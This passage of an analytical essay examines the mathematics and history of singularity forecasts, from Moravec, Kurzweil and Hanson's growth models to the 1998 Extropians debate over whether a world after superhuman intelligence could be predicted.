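Ancient output is no better as a check. Alexander writes that average income was about the same everywhere until around the year 1000, because population grew to use up any surplus. If so, a graph of total output before then is the population graph in different units. He admits that his case "depends on eyeballing a lot of graphs" and on ignoring many outliers. In one graph of income per person, he left out the periods when incomes fell. For Britain, he found a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850.

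Even perfect figures would not be enough to date an explosion that depends on machine researchers. For almost all of the period that Roodman and Alexander studied, only people made inventions, and the population grew when there was more food. The record therefore cannot show when a machine will be able to do research without people, or how much it will cost to run.

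## Must accelerating progress end in a sudden break?

Whether machine researchers would lead to a singular date depends on *b*, the rate at which discoveries get harder. This is one case of a more general rule. Take any quantity *x* that helps to produce more of itself, such as technology, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *x*¹⁺ᵃ

Dividing both sides by *x* gives a percentage growth rate of *x*ᵃ. If *a* is above zero, this rate rises as *x* grows. If *a* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *a* is below zero, *x* keeps growing, but the rate falls.

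The method used for population also works here, with 1 ÷ *x*ᵃ in place of 1 ÷ *x*. This quantity falls by *a* in every unit of time, however large *x* becomes, so if *x* starts at 1, then 1 ÷ *x*ᵃ = 1 − *at*. When *a* is above zero, 1 ÷ *x*ᵃ reaches zero at *t* = 1 ÷ *a*, and *x* becomes infinite. The hyperbolic population curve is the case where *a* is 1.

The table starts every curve at a growth rate of 2 per cent a year.

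| *a* | First doubling (years) | Fifth doubling (years) | Years until *x* is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 29.3 | 7.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 500 |
| 0 | 34.7 | 34.7 | never |
| −0.5 | 41.4 | 165.7 | never |

Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. After working through the equation, he concluded in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent even slightly above 1 produces one, "just far away". There is no singular date if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of *x*, but there is one if it rises with the square of the logarithm. A singular date does not have to bring a sudden break. When *a* is 0.1, people could live through five doublings, over about 146 years, and notice only a mild speeding-up.

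In research, better technology may raise *a* by supplying more researchers or better tools, while harder discoveries lower it. If the number of machine researchers rises in proportion to technology, *a* is 1 − *b*. If the number of researchers is fixed, *a* is −*b*, and growth slows. Growth can also stay exponential when *b* is above zero if the number of researchers grows exponentially for reasons other than better technology.

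Economists have often chosen equations to rule out explosive growth. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg discusses two economists who required that knowledge neither start from nothing nor become infinite at any finite date. Only exponential growth meets both conditions. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the present well without holding forever, and notes that physicists use theories of gravity that contain infinities.

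### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's

Moravec (1999) had first tried to put Vinge's argument into equations four years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He used *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for the power of a computer, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that *V* = exp(*W*). For example, if a better algorithm halves the work a computer has to do and a better chip layout doubles the work it can do, together they make the computer four times as effective.

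If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, *V* grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their power, or d*W*/d*t* = *V* in suitable units. The percentage growth rate of *V* is then *V* itself, so

d*V*/d*t* = *V*², which gives *V* = 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*)

This is the population hyperbola again. (Moravec put the singular date *T* at zero and therefore wrote *V* = −1/*t*.)

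He thought it most realistic to add the two contributions, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. The result is *V* = 1 ÷ (exp(*T* − *t*) − 1), which looks like Moore's law until shortly before the singular date, when *V* becomes infinite. Decades of steady progress would therefore give almost no warning. If computing power doubles every two years when people work alone, computers contribute about 3 per cent as much as people ten years before that date, a third as much four years before, and an equal amount only two years before.

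Moravec then called *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so the gains don't all multiply, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions, and most of them still led to a singularity. There was none when *V* was proportional to *W*, but there was one when *V* was proportional to *W*². In 1999 he found the cases in between hard to analyse. His 2003 equation gives a singular date whenever *V* is proportional to *W* raised to a power above 1.

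In a 2002 discussion with More, Kurzweil said he preferred to assume that *V* is proportional to *W*. Computers then add to knowledge in proportion to the knowledge that already exists, so both quantities grow exponentially. But in his data, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. To explain this, he added spending on computers, which he assumed was growing exponentially and independently. The growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially too, so knowledge follows a double exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but is still finite at every date.

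The solution Kurzweil gave in the conversation does not match his equations. It has *t* squared in the exponent, so the growth rate would rise only linearly. The correct solution has an exponential inside an exponential, as his verbal description implies. He set up the same equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

A more serious problem is the assumption that spending on computers grows independently of what computers can do. Sandberg saw no clear reason for this, since better technology makes an economy richer and a richer economy can buy more computers. If spending rises in proportion to knowledge, the percentage growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge again becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil noticed this too, but he found infinity hard to imagine and assumed that the formulas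 stop just short of it. He also argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, which would make the growth of knowledge double exponential. Both ideas are reasonable guesses rather than measurements of how much research produces.

Max More saw the Singularity as a "surge", a fast but continuous change in which people could be at different stages. He thought people would probably achieve very long lives before anyone achieved superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil contrasted this view with a "wall" of infinite change and put the disagreement down to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". This is true of the mathematics, but Kurzweil's curve could still feel like a wall to anyone living through its steepest part.

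### Do ideas get harder to find?

Computer chips test both assumptions. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet the number of components on a chip still doubled only about every two years.

If each researcher added a fixed amount to *W*, and *V* were exp(*W*), 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. If *V* were proportional to *W*, computing power would have risen far less than it did. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled about four times and chip density about 21 times. Density therefore rose roughly as the fifth power of research effort, which falls between Moravec's first assumption (exponential) and Kurzweil's (proportional).

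These figures put *b* at about 0.2 for chips, because research effort doubled a fifth as often as density. If machines could do all the research, and their research output rose in proportion to chip density, *a* would be about 0.8 and progress would accelerate towards a singular date. Ideas have become harder to find, but far too slowly to prevent that acceleration.

The calculation assumes, however, that people do all the research. Chip designers have used computers for decades, and if computers already do most of the work, the steady two-year doubling supports Kurzweil's exponential instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this objection with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they could use only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up if they received sealed computers from 2018 that contained no knowledge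 from the future. If a thousandfold better computer made design only twice as fast, people would still be doing most of the work that matters. Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and did not know the answer.

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the decline in research productivity to argue against an intelligence explosion. Good's argument works only if each generation of machines improves the next by a worthwhile amount, many times in a row. If good ideas become harder to find, each generation has a harder task than the last, and its greater intelligence may not make up for that. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since progress depends on several inputs and the slowest can hold back the rest.

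His argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for chips. Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the United States imply a *b* of about 3, so *a* would be about −2 even if machine researchers multiplied in proportion to technology. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) also reports that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the number of researchers has risen enormously. But Davidson's case for faster growth also relies on AI replacing workers, which would let an economy turn its output into more labour, as happened when extra food led to more people.

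For AI, the important value of *b* is the one for AI research itself. In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, machines that do all the research can make progress accelerate without new hardware. They considered this plausible, but the evidence comes from a period when people did the research and the supply of computers was growing quickly.

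Growth in computing power makes that evidence hard to interpret, because researchers need computers for their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four AI companies in "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" (2025). In one version of their model, extra research labour could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but it could not in the version that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. Thorstad's bottleneck objection therefore remains open, and a shortage of computing power might still limit research even if AI systems replaced the researchers.

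Thorstad's other objection is that intelligence may rise much more slowly than computing power. Under Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", for example, each doubling of computing power would add only one step of fixed size to ability. On the curve *V* = 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*), power rises about 30-million-fold between one year and one second before the singular date, which adds 25 steps. That is a much smaller gain than a 30-million-fold rise in intelligence, but at the ordinary pace of one doubling every two years, it would take 50 years. If intelligence rises this slowly with computing power, that would therefore limit the size of the break more than its speed.

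Sandberg describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that starts when machines reach roughly human ability. In the model, money buys machines that join the community of computer scientists, and a larger community shortens the time it takes computing power to double, which is four years at first. If the initial spending adds as many machines each year as there are human computer scientists, the community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. If it adds only a hundredth as many, this takes a little over 21 years, which is only about five times as long, because growth in the community speeds up further growth. The model does not account for discoveries getting harder.

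### What would make the whole economy grow that fast?

Hanson (1998) approached the question as an economist in *Is a singularity just around the corner*. He noted that income per person was doubling about every 35 years and computing power about every two, and asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computers improved.

His answer depends on the supply of and demand for investment. People usually prefer to have things sooner, so they invest only if the return is high enough. Better technology creates more projects worth investing in, but at first people respond mainly by saving more, and the return rises little. Once savings approach their limit, better technology raises the return instead, and growth can become very fast.

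To raise growth substantially, an invention has to improve the *worst* project that anyone still thinks worth funding, so it would have to improve almost every kind of capital. Making a few projects extremely profitable would not be enough, because competition uses up the gain. For example, one studio may own the right to make the next Batman film, but many had earlier competed to create a popular series. Each competitor starts as soon as the expected return is acceptable, even if everyone would do better by waiting.

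Bottlenecks make a sudden break difficult. Hanson pointed out that even nearly free electricity would have only a small effect at first, since most of what customers pay is for delivery. Similarly, companies with cheap computers still have too few people who understand both computers and the business. He concluded that no single technology seemed likely to set off explosive growth quickly.

The combined effect of all technologies might still do so. By Hanson's estimate, savings rose from 13 per cent of their limit in 1750 to 34 per cent in 1825, 50 per cent in 1905 and 68 per cent in 1995. Extending the trend gave nearly 100 per cent around 2150. With his other figures for 1995, his equations give total growth of 3.4 per cent a year at 68 per cent of the limit, 14 per cent at 90 per cent and 158 per cent at 99 per cent. (Hanson labelled this formula as growth per person, but it matches his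 figures only as total growth.)

The date is very uncertain. The estimate for 1750 comes from only two countries, and the limit depends on how much of an investment's benefit goes to the investor, which Hanson did not know. The calculation also assumes that people's attitudes to risk and waiting stay the same. His argument about bottlenecks does not depend on any of these figures and is a more useful reply to the forecast of 2035. Even if brain-equivalent hardware arrived on time, the economy would need much more than cheap computing to grow as fast as computers improve.

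An artificial worker that could do nearly every job might be the exception, since it would improve many kinds of investment at once and remove the shortage of trained people. Sandberg reports that in another 1998 model, Hanson found that machines able to replace workers would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast, doubling in months. Wages would fall with the price of the machines. This growth does not require faster technological progress, because factories can make artificial workers much faster than families can raise human ones.

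### A series of exponentials

On 5 June 1998, a little over two months after the date on his first paper, Hanson gave the Extropians list a much earlier date. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might change to a faster kind of growth "within the next 50 years or so", and would then take between a month and four years to double. His date changed because he had used a different method, not because he had changed his view of any particular technology.

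In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) introduced the idea that history consists of long periods of exponential growth with fairly short transitions between them. He fitted such a model to estimates of world output over the last two million years.

| Period | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
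| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Industry has such a late date and short doubling time because in Hanson's model the change from farming to industry was still under way. The economy was actually doubling about every 15 years, and he expected the doubling time to fall gradually to six. This change was smooth because farming and industry had helped each other, while the earlier change from hunting to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for land.

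Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola that became infinite in 2004. It fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters, but it does describe the same long acceleration without a singular date.

Each period grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. If growth sped up that much again, the economy would double every one to three weeks, and a later version of Hanson's paper put the doubling time in "days, not years". In one of his examples, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047, if nothing slows it down, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This would be as sudden a break as anything Vinge described, although growth is exponential both before and after it.

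Two past changes are very little to base a forecast on. When Hanson assumed that industry would multiply output by as much as hunting or farming had, the next change should have come in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper in 2000. Other assumptions gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. He also tested the model using only figures up to 1900. The doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded from this that dates are less reliable than growth rates.

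Recent growth does not support Hanson's six-year doubling time either, because doublings have been getting slower. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which also uses Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, lists a doubling in the 15 years up to 1975, another in the 20 years up to 1995, and a longer one after that. The older figures also count against Hanson, since output took about 1,000 years to double up to AD 1000 and then only about 600, whereas steady farming growth would have kept the doubling time near 900 years.

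But those older figures are weak evidence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* who had built a competing model went further and doubted that "fancy math gives us more insight than hand-wavy verbal debate".

Hanson wrote in 2008 that growth could slow down because innovators use up the easy ideas, or speed up because a larger economy can explore more ideas at once (quoted in Econlib 2008). These two effects make up *a*, and past changes in the growth rate do not show which will be stronger next time. He also predicted that growth could become 60 to 250 times faster, with the economy doubling in a week to a month. The actual doubling time was 15 years, which would give a range of three weeks to three months, so his figures seem to rely on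 the six-year doubling time that the economy had not reached.

A sudden break does not require growth to speed up. Sandberg describes an argument by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence improves at a steady rate. People can hardly tell one very unintelligent machine from another, so for a long time they notice little progress. Then the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability and keep improving. This would look like a sudden jump, but its timing would depend on where human ability lies on the scale, which no growth curve shows.

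### A fastest moment instead of a break

The FAQ by Krieger and colleagues defines the Singularity as the time of fastest progress before physical limits slow it down. This definition requires no sudden break, and nothing becomes infinite. It also makes the Singularity almost certain to happen, since any progress that speeds up and later slows down must have a fastest moment.

The usual curve for this is the logistic, which is S-shaped. If there is a fixed amount *K* to discover and people know *X* of it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to *X* × (*K* − *X*). It grows fastest when people know half of what there is to know. But the *percentage* growth rate is proportional to *K* − *X*, so it falls from the start. The logistic curve therefore lacks the feature that the FAQ began with, a growth rate that rises as more people make more discoveries.

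Multiplying the right-hand side by *X* again restores that feature. Growth is then nearly hyperbolic at first. The percentage growth rate peaks when people know half of *K*, and the amount of new knowledge per year peaks when they know two-thirds, so "the time of fastest progress" could mean two different dates. On either curve, the rate of progress rises and falls smoothly, and people might recognise the peak only long afterwards, once progress had clearly slowed.

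The period of fastest progress could even be in the past. According to Sandberg, D. J. LePoire fitted logistic curves to the development of different fields of physics and put the centre of the whole process in 1925. That date sounds plausible because quantum mechanics emerged in the 1920s, but a list of currently recognised fields leaves out any that are still undiscovered, so it tends to make physics look nearly complete.

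Physical limits on the economy are real but may be far off. In *The future of growth*, Vinding estimates that our galaxy contains about 3.3 times as much ordinary matter outside stars as inside them. Turning all of it into stars and using their energy would support only about another 50 years of growth at 2.3 per cent a year. Because nothing can travel faster than light, the volume of space that people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. These limits rule out endless exponential growth in energy use, but they still allow a very sharp rise first, because present-day technology is nowhere near them.

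### Charts of milestones

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil and Korotayev later used, looked for the point in the history of the universe when change is fastest. He collected turning points from several sources and assumed that a milestone marks a larger jump in complexity when the next one follows sooner. Sandberg reports that a logistic curve fitted the data best, with the present about halfway along it, which would mean that change is now about as fast as it will ever be.

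Kurzweil plotted the same milestones and concluded that the rate of major changes was doubling every decade, while Korotayev's hyperbola becomes infinite in 2029. The same history has therefore been used to support a logistic curve that will slow down, continued exponential growth, and a curve that becomes infinite. All three can look alike before the midpoint of the logistic curve, and the differences appear only in future years.

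Modis objected to Kurzweil's use of his data, partly because the sources were not independent. If several authors learned the same outline of history, combining their lists counts one judgement several times.

The FAQ answer proposes giving each event a score for importance and counting only those above a fixed cut-off. This would work if the scores were fair, but they depend on the scorer's judgment. The invention of agriculture usually counts as one event, although it took thousands of years and many separate discoveries. The transistor, the microchip and the personal computer all appeared within about thirty years and can easily count as three. A stricter cut-off doesn't remove this bias, because the scorer has already divided the recent past into smaller events.

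Sandberg adds that recent events can feel more dramatic, and that people can unconsciously choose examples that fit their expectations. People who already believe in a singularity are also more likely to try fitting a curve that has one. Gerald Hawkins fitted a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought, to just five points. Each interval between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before, so the dates converge on 2053. The formula puts the next two mindsteps after 1926 in about 2021 and 2045.

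Robert Aunger treated new ways of controlling the flow of energy as milestones and found that the gaps between them had shortened over history but levelled off during the last century. He expected another transition to begin around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years, without a technological singularity.

A better test would compare lists written at different times. If the bunching of events is real, a chart drawn from histories written in 1800 should point to roughly the same date for the singularity as a modern one. If the bunching comes mainly from memory, the old chart should point to a date soon after 1800, and the date should move forward with each generation of historians.

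## Could anyone foresee what comes after?

The curves and charts were attempts to predict when the Singularity would come. Vinge also claimed that people cannot know what will follow once superhuman intelligence exists. If he was right, people could predict little of use beyond the date of the Singularity.

Hanson organised the 1998 discussion because he thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test any one idea. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. The open debate on the Extropians list ran from 6 to 20 September. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked everyone to make clear which claims they were debating before they got too far.

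### The argument in steps

Vinge never set out his reasoning formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. People will create superhuman intelligence.
2. Superhuman minds will then decide the course of events.
3. People cannot understand a mind far above their own, any more than a goldfish can understand a person.
4. Nobody can predict events that depend on decisions they cannot understand.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that "the singularity" could mean extremely fast progress, the creation of superhuman machines, or a time beyond which people can predict almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear which belonged to the definition. If superhuman machines arrived and people had predicted the results fairly well, one could say either that there was no Singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal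 question, but one worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand each other.

The argument depends most on its third step, because the first two could be true of a future that people foresee quite well, just as a child can often predict the parents who run the household. The third step also has the least support. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it, only an intuition and some reasons behind it. He therefore defended both a strong version, in which the world of superhuman minds is unknowable, and a mild one, in which progress in that world is "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought the mild version was still very credible.

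### Predicting without understanding

People on the list often compared humans to insects rather than goldfish. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) drew a less gloomy conclusion from this comparison than most people did. His post is the first of fifteen that Hanson selected from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Finney wrote that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand people shows very little. But they do have a working model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and knows when to rest. Finney thought this model also predicts people reasonably well, at the level of detail the butterfly needs. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully. Humans might similarly predict the simple things about superhuman minds that matter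 most to humans, without following those minds' thoughts.

This is a good reply to the fourth step because it shows that prediction does not always need understanding. But a butterfly's model can be right every day and still fail to predict that somebody is about to plough the meadow. Insects have also had a very long time to adapt to large animals, and the species that failed to adapt have died out. People would have no such history with superhuman minds.

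Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that predictions are rarely certain. Nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but it was very likely given the evidence. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to call the future unpredictable in the strong sense, which would mean that we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. At the very least, physics and mathematics rule some things out. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. If the theory is right, even a superhuman intelligence could not get around that limit. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds could reach any goal that people can state and objectively check, but he accepted that Nielsen's examples were clear goals that nobody could reach.

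These limits are real, but they only rule out some of the things a superhuman mind might do. Most people want to know what it will do, and Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

Bostrom tried to fill this gap by predicting a superhuman machine's goals. He argued that if people build the machine without making a serious mistake, it will have the values they gave it and enough power to arrange the world to suit them. Someone who knows which values the most influential people will hold at that time can then narrow the future down to a few possibilities. This depends on the builders avoiding such a mistake, which Vinge doubted they would. Bostrom also conceded that knowing the goal might not reveal the result. For example, it would be hard to work out what the universe would look like if a machine were built to create as much pleasure as possible.

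Bostrom was more confident that superhuman intelligence would spread through space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Mitchell Porter later announced on the list that he had discovered what would really happen by flipping a coin for each disputed question, and the result went against Bostrom's sphere.

### Is a person a goldfish?

Hanson disputed the third step. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, whereas people can. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and narrow ones, and he counted people as general. People also have several sciences of the mind to work with, and a group can understand things that no member could understand alone. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to foresee the further ahead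 we look, as it always has, without a point where foresight suddenly ends.

Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar point by comparing minds to computers. He thought a superhuman mind might differ from a person's only as a computer with a lot of memory differs from one with very little. If so, an open-minded person with enough time and data could follow anything the superhuman mind worked out.

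The difficulty is having "enough time." In his thought experiment about confinement, Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors. A captor who needs ten years to understand the prisoner's plan may understand it perfectly, but far too late. Hanson and Sullivan therefore have a strong case that people could understand superhuman minds in general terms, but a weaker one that people could do so in time to predict anything.

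Vinge moved some way towards Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. It might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose decisions depend on a vast amount of unconscious work. People already rely on processes they aren't aware of, so this kind of mind is fairly easy to imagine.

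That mostly satisfied Hanson, who wrote on the second day of the debate that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted to know why.

Hanson read Vinge as saying that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had sped up enormously in the past century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied that computers might have to pass some threshold before they made a noticeable difference. He also suggested that new ideas might come out of laboratories much faster than society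 could absorb them, so that growth figures would miss most of the change. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

Vinge then restated his position in a way that left the world after the singularity "not at all specified or restricted", and listed some scenarios. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge was defending a specific concept, but now thought that "singularity" meant little more than big changes when superhuman minds arrive.

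In later interviews, Vinge returned to the strong wording. He told Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", and told Reason that it is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He may have been simplifying for the public, but most readers saw these versions.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and that some of Vinge's fans told others off for trying to think past it. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the change is slow, it is "a matter of life and death that we do so". His reply is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that people can know nothing about the world afterwards. Bostrom had pointed out that if that were true, people would have no reason to try to steer towards a good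 one.

### Superhuman organisations and resistance

Sullivan argued on the list that most of what people expected from the Singularity had already happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but companies build them. The head of such a company is human, yet makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of work by others. On this view, language, money, writing and law had produced superhuman intelligence long ago. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said much the same.

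Companies show that people can live with something too complex for any of them to understand. But companies are easier to predict than a new kind of mind, because they are made of people, who mostly want familiar things. Vinge had used companies differently in a short 1996 essay that he attached to his replies. He pointed out that firms merge, split and pass on their knowledge even when they fail, and that bacteria share genes in a similar way. Superhuman minds on a network might do the same with parts of themselves, so that nobody could say where one self ended and the next began. He offered this as one "possible flavor of unknowability", although it describes in fairly close detail a world that he called beyond human knowing.

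The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had a different objection, which Nielsen quoted in full in his reply. Benford wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term in a physics equation represents something like friction, and Benford meant breakdowns, power failures and the anger of those left behind. He thought a few people might pass beyond everyone else's view, but they would still need physical protection and supplies, and most of humanity would hardly notice that they had gone.

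Whether friction prevents a mathematical singularity depends on the kind of friction. A quantity that grows hyperbolically, starting at 2 per cent a year, would become infinite in 50 years. If friction takes a constant one percentage point off the growth rate, the quantity still becomes infinite, but after about 69 years. Friction of two percentage points or more would stop the growth from the start, so the quantity would never become infinite. Weaker friction can prevent the singularity only if it increases as growth speeds up. Friction from a shortage of energy or materials could increase in this way, but friction from ordinary breakdowns might not.

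Nielsen similarly objected that interruptions might be temporary, and that the rest of humanity could follow once they ended. He did find one idea in Benford's comment useful: an individual might change very quickly while society changed slowly, so each timescale needs its own argument. Vinge expected the superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure before long. If so, they would not need the people left behind, whose future would depend on decisions those people could not see.

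### The moving horizon

Some writers defined the Singularity as a prediction horizon, the time beyond which people in the present can say nothing useful about the future. Michael Lorrey pointed out that as people become more intelligent, they can see further, so the horizon moves away as they approach it. He concluded that nobody will ever reach the Singularity. He added that some people alive in 1998 already could not comprehend the civilisation growing up on the internet. Broderick joked in reply that this was why they used such "awe-struck terms of worship" as *geek* and *nerd*.

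A simple example shows when Lorrey is right. Suppose people can foresee only one doubling of technology. The table gives the last year they can foresee, first if technology doubles every 20 years, and then if it follows a hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite in 2035.

| Present year | View ends (doubling every 20 years) | View ends (hyperbolic curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2015 | 2015 |
| 2015 | 2035 | 2025 |
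| 2025 | 2045 | 2030 |
| 2034 | 2054 | mid-2034 |

In the middle column, the horizon always stays 20 years ahead. Somebody in 2015 might say that nothing after 2035 is foreseeable, but in 2025 the same person would say 2045. In the last column, the distance people can foresee falls to zero in 2035. That date comes entirely from the growth curve, not from the idea of a horizon. If people's foresight improved along with their technology, even this horizon might keep moving.

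Vinge accepted part of this, agreeing that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon and not a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because ordinary human flexibility had been enough to reach earlier horizons, whereas he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had merely widened.

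His answer holds for his definition, which depends on superhuman intelligence. The creation of a superhuman mind can have a date even if its consequences are unclear. Lorrey's objection defeats only someone who defines the Singularity solely by whether people can foresee what comes after, and then puts a year on it.

### Which version can have a date?

By the time of his 2002 conversation with Kurzweil, More had sorted these meanings into three. The first is the wall, or prediction horizon. The second is an AI-driven takeoff, which he also called "Moravec's Singularity", in which superhuman AI immediately follows human-level AI and surpasses people. In happier variants, the machines raise people to their own level by uploading them. The third is the surge that More himself expected.

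The takeoff is the easiest to date, because one can name the machine that starts it and estimate when it will be built. Yudkowsky gave an example in an essay that Hanson quoted to the list. At the old rate of progress, computers would match people at "around 2035". If they then did the research themselves, they would double their speed in two years, again in one year, again in six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so computing power would become infinite in about 2039. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant this only as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. The structure is still useful because it includes both a starting date and a reason for what follows.

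More and Kurzweil discussed 2035 in connection with the wall, though More noted that the idea of a wall does not require any particular year. One argument for choosing a year, he wrote, is that superhuman intelligence would break all the old rules instantly. On that argument, the wall's date depends entirely on the date of the takeoff, so someone who expects slow progress after the first superhuman machine has no reason to put a wall at that date.

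A surge has no single date, since historians could disagree over when it began. Max More thought in 2002 that people were "already at the very near edge" of the change from human to transhuman, whereas the Extropians' FAQ had put the near edge in 2035. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different changes, but they show that a date means little unless the forecaster says what begins then.

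### The comparison with the Rapture

The people who discussed the Singularity were well aware that it resembled the Rapture, the moment in some forms of Christianity when God takes believers up to heaven. Sandberg's Transhuman Page mentions that some considered the idea "technocalyptic dreaming". The phrase "the Rapture for nerds", from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, became a common way to mock it, although one reader on Usenet pointed out that the nerds in the book turn out to be right.

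During the 1998 debate, Yudkowsky retold the whole argument in the style of the King James Bible. In his version, the Singularity appears to each person according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician sees models break down, Hanson the economist sees another revolution whose pace can be known, and Yudkowsky sees the triumph of intelligence. Science fiction writers, who have watched the government ruin the space program, expect a shortage of infrastructure. The joke applies to doubters and believers alike, so it isn't evidence for either side.

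More was worried about how belief affected behaviour. He already knew supporters of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. He feared that "Passive Singularitarians" would likewise wait for other people's work on the Singularity to rescue them. He thought a fixed date made this more likely, and a belief that the event was inevitable even more so. He worried that some of Vinge's own phrases came close to promising a "Future Rapture". Kurzweil also disliked passive belief, but suggested that people might long for salvation so that they could anticipate the Singularity. He offered no evidence for this, and fear of death would explain the longing equally well.

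More's warning about passivity does not apply to everyone. Yudkowsky, for example, held the extravagant belief that he could build a superhuman machine himself with enough money and help. His T-shirts were printed with "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target date rather than a prediction.

In the 1970 edition of *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, a history of medieval movements, Norman Cohn defined millenarian salvation as collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. A sudden and happy Singularity in 2035 would meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, because its supporters expected ordinary engineering to produce it. Vinge's version also fits poorly because he thought it might end in human extinction. More's surge is neither sudden nor the same for everyone. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010) compared popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish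 and Christian apocalypses and found a similar hope of escaping bodily limits in a transformed world.

These comparisons may explain why the idea appeals to people, but explaining a belief is not evidence against it. If a man believes the 2035 forecast because he is afraid of dying, his belief is not evidence either way, since he would probably hold it whether or not it was true. His fear has no bearing on the number of neurons in a brain or the doubling time of computer chips. But beliefs held for such reasons do weaken any argument from popularity, such as the FAQ's remark that 2035 was the most common guess.

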